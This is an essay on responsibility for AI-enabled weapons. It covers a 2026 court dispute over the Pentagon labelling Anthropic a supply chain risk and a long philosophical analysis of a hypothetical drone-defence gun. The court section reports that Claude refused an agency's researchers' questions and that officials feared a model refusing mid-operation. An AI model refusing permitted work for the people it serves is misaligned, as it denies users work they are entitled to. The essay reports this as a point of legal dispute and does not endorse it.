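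Talks broke down in early 2026. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

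In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with the administration, Thayer (2026) replied that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of essential software.

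On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the government only had to show a reasonable concern about national security, not that Anthropic had bad motives. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.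 The court still thought it significant that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The label under the second law remained in force.

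Also on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks". According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That description is broader than the two restrictions TechRadar lists. He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

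Both sides based part of their argument on reliability. Anthropic worried about a model that kills the wrong people, and the Pentagon worried about one that fails when troops depend on it. The depot gun's designers face the same two dangers when they choose a threshold. Anthropic's argument would be easier to test if the company named an error rate and a trial that a future model could pass. The Pentagon's standard of "any lawful purpose" is also incomplete, because a weapon can be lawful and still hurt bystanders more often than its buyer would accept.

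*Boyle* encourages a supplier that knows of a danger to warn the government and then let the government choose. In this dispute, Anthropic went further and refused the use, which protects people only if no other supplier allows it. A firm has good reason to refuse when it thinks a buyer will ignore its warning, but an army also has good reason not to depend on software whose supplier may object during a war. For a weapon like the depot gun, the contract could reduce this conflict by listing the permitted uses and the test results required to add new ones. It could also guarantee that software already in service keeps working while the two sides argue.

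## Judging who is morally responsible

A court may clear the depot gun's manufacturer because the army approved the design, and the law of war may excuse the army because its mistake was reasonable. The families of the pilot and passenger can accept both conclusions and still believe that someone wronged them. Whether they are right depends on what the people who built and bought the gun owed to strangers it might kill by mistake.

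### Aims, side effects and rates

The ban on attacking civilians applies to intentional attacks. When the software mistook a light aircraft for a drone, nobody intended to attack civilians, so the ban is no basis for blaming anyone.

Harm that people foresee and accept comes under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

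- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person aims only at the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The commander who left the gun on while drones crossed the village could meet all four conditions. Critics object that this reasoning fails for AI weapons because a machine has no intentions. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, replies that no weapon has ever had intentions. The reasoning depends on whether the commander judged the harm proportionate and had no less harmful means available.

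That reply works for the village, where the commander could see the houses and weigh the danger. But the gun fired at the pilot's own aircraft, not at a target near him, and nobody at the depot had considered that it might kill him.

One could instead apply the doctrine to the engineers who set the firing threshold. They can foresee a rate of harm, but not who will be harmed or where. If the army buys 100 guns at setting B with the heat camera, the engineers can expect about one injury a year. The guns would also stop about 7,600 hostile drones, which seems enough to justify one injury. Without the camera, the guns would stop 8,000 drones and injure about ten people, which might pass the test too. The doctrine does not require the engineers to choose the safer design.

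Michael Walzer found double effect too permissive for a similar reason. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he added a duty of due care: soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. One of his examples comes from Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, whose unit was clearing cellars with grenades. Richards and another man shouted into one cellar twice, although a warning gave any German soldiers below a chance to prepare. They were about to throw their grenades when a young woman who was hiding there with her family called out.

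Due care comes closest to the standard a designer needs, but it has to be adapted. Richards could see the cellar he was about to attack, whereas a designer has to look for dangers that may be years away. Richards also risked his own life, while the designer of the gun risks money, time and perhaps a career. Some precautions endanger the guards rather than the designer, as the heat camera does when it blocks a correct shot. A designer should be much more willing to spend the firm's money on safety than to risk the guards' lives.

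### Sparrow's argument

Due care tells people what to do beforehand. It doesn't settle who is responsible if they take care and the weapon kills the wrong person anyway. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that for sufficiently autonomous weapons the answer is nobody, and that armies should therefore not use them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
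2. A weapon that really chooses its own targets will sometimes kill wrongly.
3. Its programmers are not fairly responsible, because they could neither control nor predict its choice.
4. Its commander is not fairly responsible, because his orders did not determine that choice.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that it does so deliberately, for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough that his commander does not fully control him but too immature to bear the blame himself.

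The depot gun does not act on reasons of its own. Sparrow compares weapons that are merely unpredictable to long-range artillery, whose commander accepts the risk of a stray shell when he orders it to fire. By that account, the depot gun does not fall into the responsibility gap Sparrow describes. His premises still matter here because several of them also apply to mistakes.

### Must somebody answer for every death?

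Sparrow defends his first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he rejects weapons whose victims typically have nobody to hold responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

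If responsibility means blame, the word "typically" can make the premise count against a safer gun. At setting B without the heat camera, the gun hurts about ten people in a century. The camera would have spared nine of them, so those nine can blame whoever left it out. With the camera, the gun hurts about one person in a century, and perhaps nobody is to blame for that. The share of victims with nobody to blame would then rise from a tenth to all of them.

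Sparrow can avoid this result if responsibility means having to answer for a decision, which is different from being guilty. Filler gives the example of a navy captain who was asleep when her ship was in a negligent collision. She loses her command anyway, because she was answerable for how the crew worked. Relatives who ask why someone died want this kind of answer. An army can provide one if, before it uses the gun, it names the people who set the error limit, approved the evidence and chose the site.

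### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow holds programmers responsible only for negligence. If they disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, he thinks responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. He thinks holding programmers responsible for the actions of a weapon that learns would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, trace responsibility from designer to commander to operator. They question whether disclosure is enough, because a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may be too dangerous to use at all, and its designers have a duty to make it safe. Citing the political scientist Marcus Schulzke, they add that even a learning robot can act only within a range its makers set. The comparison of designers with parents is weak for the same reason, since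 engineers who cannot predict each shot can still fit a stop that keeps the barrel from pointing at a village.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn also report a simple rule from the security scholar Armin Krishnan. Under this rule, the manufacturer is at fault if a robot departs from its specified parameters, and the commander is at fault if someone uses it in illegal circumstances. Neither condition applies to the paraglider's death. The gun worked as specified and the commander used it lawfully, but somebody had decided that a missing radio signal was a reason to fire.

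Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish a commander for a choice that a machine made. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, answers that an autonomous weapon is only a sophisticated tool, and that armies already hold commanders responsible for what they should have known about the people and weapons they send to fight. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi family after telling a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman also discusses Captor, a US Navy mine that released a torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. Officers could not control each launch, but they knew that every such system makes errors, and they could choose where and when to lay the mines.

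In both examples the commanders had information they could act on. If nobody had tested the depot gun in low evening sun, its commander had no warning about light aircraft at sunset. Schieman answers the complaint that blaming him would be unfair with "so much the worse for fairness", which concedes much of Sparrow's point. Schieman's argument is more useful for finding negligence earlier in the process, because he wants people to settle fail-safes and safety-testing standards before they use a weapon, and a commander in the field decides few of those.

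Another reply is that people can agree to be responsible. Royakkers and Olsthoorn describe a proposal by the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in which a senior officer accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, as one of the burdens of high rank. Under this proposal, if no officer will accept responsibility, the army should not use the weapon.

Some philosophers extend this idea to designers who know the weapon is not fully predictable and freely accept responsibility for it. They would still forbid designers from accepting responsibility on these terms for weapons meant to kill people, because doing so risks other people's lives. But they classify weapons by purpose, and the depot gun is meant to destroy drones, so their rule might allow it even though it also puts the paraglider's life at risk.

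An officer who must sign such a promise will probably ask harder questions about the tests. It is also fair to demand an explanation from her later, because she agreed to give one. But signing cannot make her guilty of an error she could not have prevented, just as volunteering to serve a thief's sentence does not make someone guilty of the theft.

Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse. A robot with that capacity would deserve the same concern as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would not spare anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the wider worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Present weapons are not appropriate subjects of punishment. Scrapping the depot gun might protect the next pilot, but it would not punish the gun.

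### When many people contribute

In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) argues that there is no moral gap, even if there is a legal one. He holds that commanders and politicians who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible if they use it and it causes unjust harm. In his view, designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller (2025) is slightly more cautious in a journal article published in October, where he says only that there is "arguably" no gap.

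Miller illustrates shared responsibility with a drone strike. A soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts study pictures from a drone, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They kill the man together, so they are jointly responsible, although each has a different task.

The depot gun is a looser joint effort, because its engineers, testers and crew may never meet, and a firm that supplies the camera may not know that it will go into a weapon. Miller's condition about knowledge would excuse that firm. But nearly everyone else knows that the gun will sometimes make mistakes. If that knowledge were enough for blame, an engineer who did everything possible to prevent mistakes would be as guilty as one who hid a defect. Miller's account is therefore more useful for identifying who has to answer for the harm than for deciding how much blame each person deserves.

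Royakkers and Olsthoorn warn of the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out each person's share of the responsibility when a large group produces a result. Suppose five teams work on the gun, and each relaxes its safety margin slightly to save time. Each change adds only 2 wrong engagements per 100,000 harmless objects, but together they add 10 per 100,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the buyer's entire allowance.

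A team that knew about the other changes did something worse than a team that reasonably believed its change was the only one, so the five teams should not share the blame equally. The more important failure may be that nobody was adding up the changes. Miller proposes attaching such duties to particular jobs in advance. The manufacturer could require one engineer to track the total and give her the power to stop delivery. She would be at fault if she neglected the task, and the firm's managers would be at fault if the firm had never created the job. Filler similarly argues that gaps in accountability come from what institutions choose or neglect to do, not from the technology.

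### Three designers

Suppose three designers each led work on the recognition software for a different depot gun, and each gun later shot down a light aircraft, killing two people.

Marsh, an engineer, deleted the sunset results to meet the delivery date, hiding that his software mistook light aircraft for drones on 1 pass in 20. Lowe's software had the same defect, but she never tested it in low sun, although a few evenings with a hired aircraft would have cost only $30,000. In 60 passes she would have had about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Finch ran that test, corrected the defect, met the buyer's limit in a full trial and reported the errors that remained possible. His gun then made one of the rare errors that the buyer had accepted.

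| | Blame | Repair | Explanation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Heavy, for the deceit and the deaths | Confess, help correct every gun, contribute to compensation | What he saw, what he deleted and who knew | Remorse |
| Lowe | Less, for carelessness | Admit the omission, run the missing test for every gun | Why she skipped the test | Guilt about the omission |
| Finch | None | Help find out whether the error is now preventable | What risk remained, and why people accepted it | Sorrow, without guilt |

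Marsh did not want anyone to die, but meeting a delivery date does not justify a 1 in 20 risk on each pass, so the doctrine of double effect does not excuse him. He also took a decision away from the commander, who could have switched the gun off at sunset.

Lowe failed to take due care. The test she skipped was cheap, and the firm, not the guards, would have paid for it. How much blame she deserves depends on why she skipped it. If a manager refused her the money, he deserves much of the blame. She also deserves little blame if nobody in her field had reason to suspect trouble in low sun.

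Suppose a colleague of Lowe's skipped the same test on an identical gun, but the army put that gun where no light aircraft fly, so it killed nobody. Most people would blame Lowe more, although the only difference was the local air traffic, which neither of them knew about. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in 1976. It arises because people commonly believe that we deserve blame only for what we control, but also that someone who causes a death has done something worse than someone equally careless who doesn't.

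The two beliefs conflict less if we separate blame from the other debts in the table. Lowe and her colleague were equally careless and deserve equal blame, but only Lowe owes families an explanation and some form of repair. Similarly, Schieman thinks Green's commanders might have been negligent even if Green had killed nobody. A manufacturer that disciplines people only after a death would not discipline Lowe's colleague, even though the army might later move his gun to a depot near an airfield.

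Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people would tell him he was not to blame, but would think less of him if he accepted this too easily. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret". Finch should feel something similar, and should be willing to meet the families if they want to. He has no wrongdoing to apologise for, provided the accepted error rate was fair, which Simpson and Müller's argument about risk is meant to establish.

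Finch was unlucky, but an army that runs 100 such guns could expect an accident like this. The army accepted the error rate and benefits from the guns, so it should compensate the families whether or not anyone was at fault. Finch is innocent in this case, but once investigators know what caused the error, a designer who leaves it in the next version is much more to blame.

In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), the ethicist Jai Galliott argues that designers are not absolved when a weapon goes out of control, because they know this can happen. That is right in the sense that Finch must answer for his design. But knowing the risk cannot be enough to make him blameworthy, because he would then have been guilty from the day he took the job, however well he did it.

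### Refusing the work and reporting a danger

The philosopher John Forge, Galliott's opponent in that debate, thinks Finch should not have taken the job. He argues that it is wrong to provide the means to harm people without good reason to believe that this will prevent at least as much harm. He thinks designers can rarely have such a reason, because a design outlasts the war that prompted it. The Soviet Union was justified in building T-34 tanks to fight Germany, but its troops later used tanks of the same design to help suppress the East German uprising of 1953. Forge concludes that engineers should refuse all weapons research, though he does not hold a designer responsible for every later killing.

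Galliott thinks that people with the skill and resources to prevent harm have a duty to use them, and that a less reputable manufacturer may take over if they withdraw. He wants firms to let engineers build in limits or turn down projects without fear of reprimand. But the argument about a worse replacement could excuse joining almost any project, and it is convincing only if the engineer has enough authority to make the weapon safer. Finch had that authority, but a junior programmer whose managers routinely overruled her would mostly be improving their reputation.

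Forge's standard is too strict for the depot gun, since refusing to build any defence against drones also leaves people in danger. His worry about later use is still a good reason to restrict where the gun will work and who may buy it. An engineer may reasonably decline weapons work for reasons of conscience, and must refuse an order to delete test results or hide a known defect.

Refusing an order does not remove the danger if a colleague then carries it out. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. An engineer who saw Marsh delete the sunset results should therefore tell the firm's safety staff and, if they do nothing, the buyer.

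Going public is harder to justify. The philosopher Richard De George, writing in 1981 about the Ford Pinto's dangerous fuel tank, thought an engineer may do so if the product threatens serious harm and the engineer has told a superior and then tried every channel inside the firm. He thought the engineer is obliged to do so only if he or she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to believe that publicity will prevent the harm. Publicity about a weapon could also show an enemy how to fool it, so an inspector general or a legislative committee with security clearance is usually a better choice than a newspaper.

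De George's advice to try every internal channel assumes there is time. If the gun is already in service and a light aircraft passes every evening in low sun, the gun will probably fire at one within a month. An engineer who spent that month on internal appeals would probably be too late. When a weapon with a known defect is in use, the engineer should warn the firm and the buyer on the same day, and the contract should name the official who will receive the buyer's warning.
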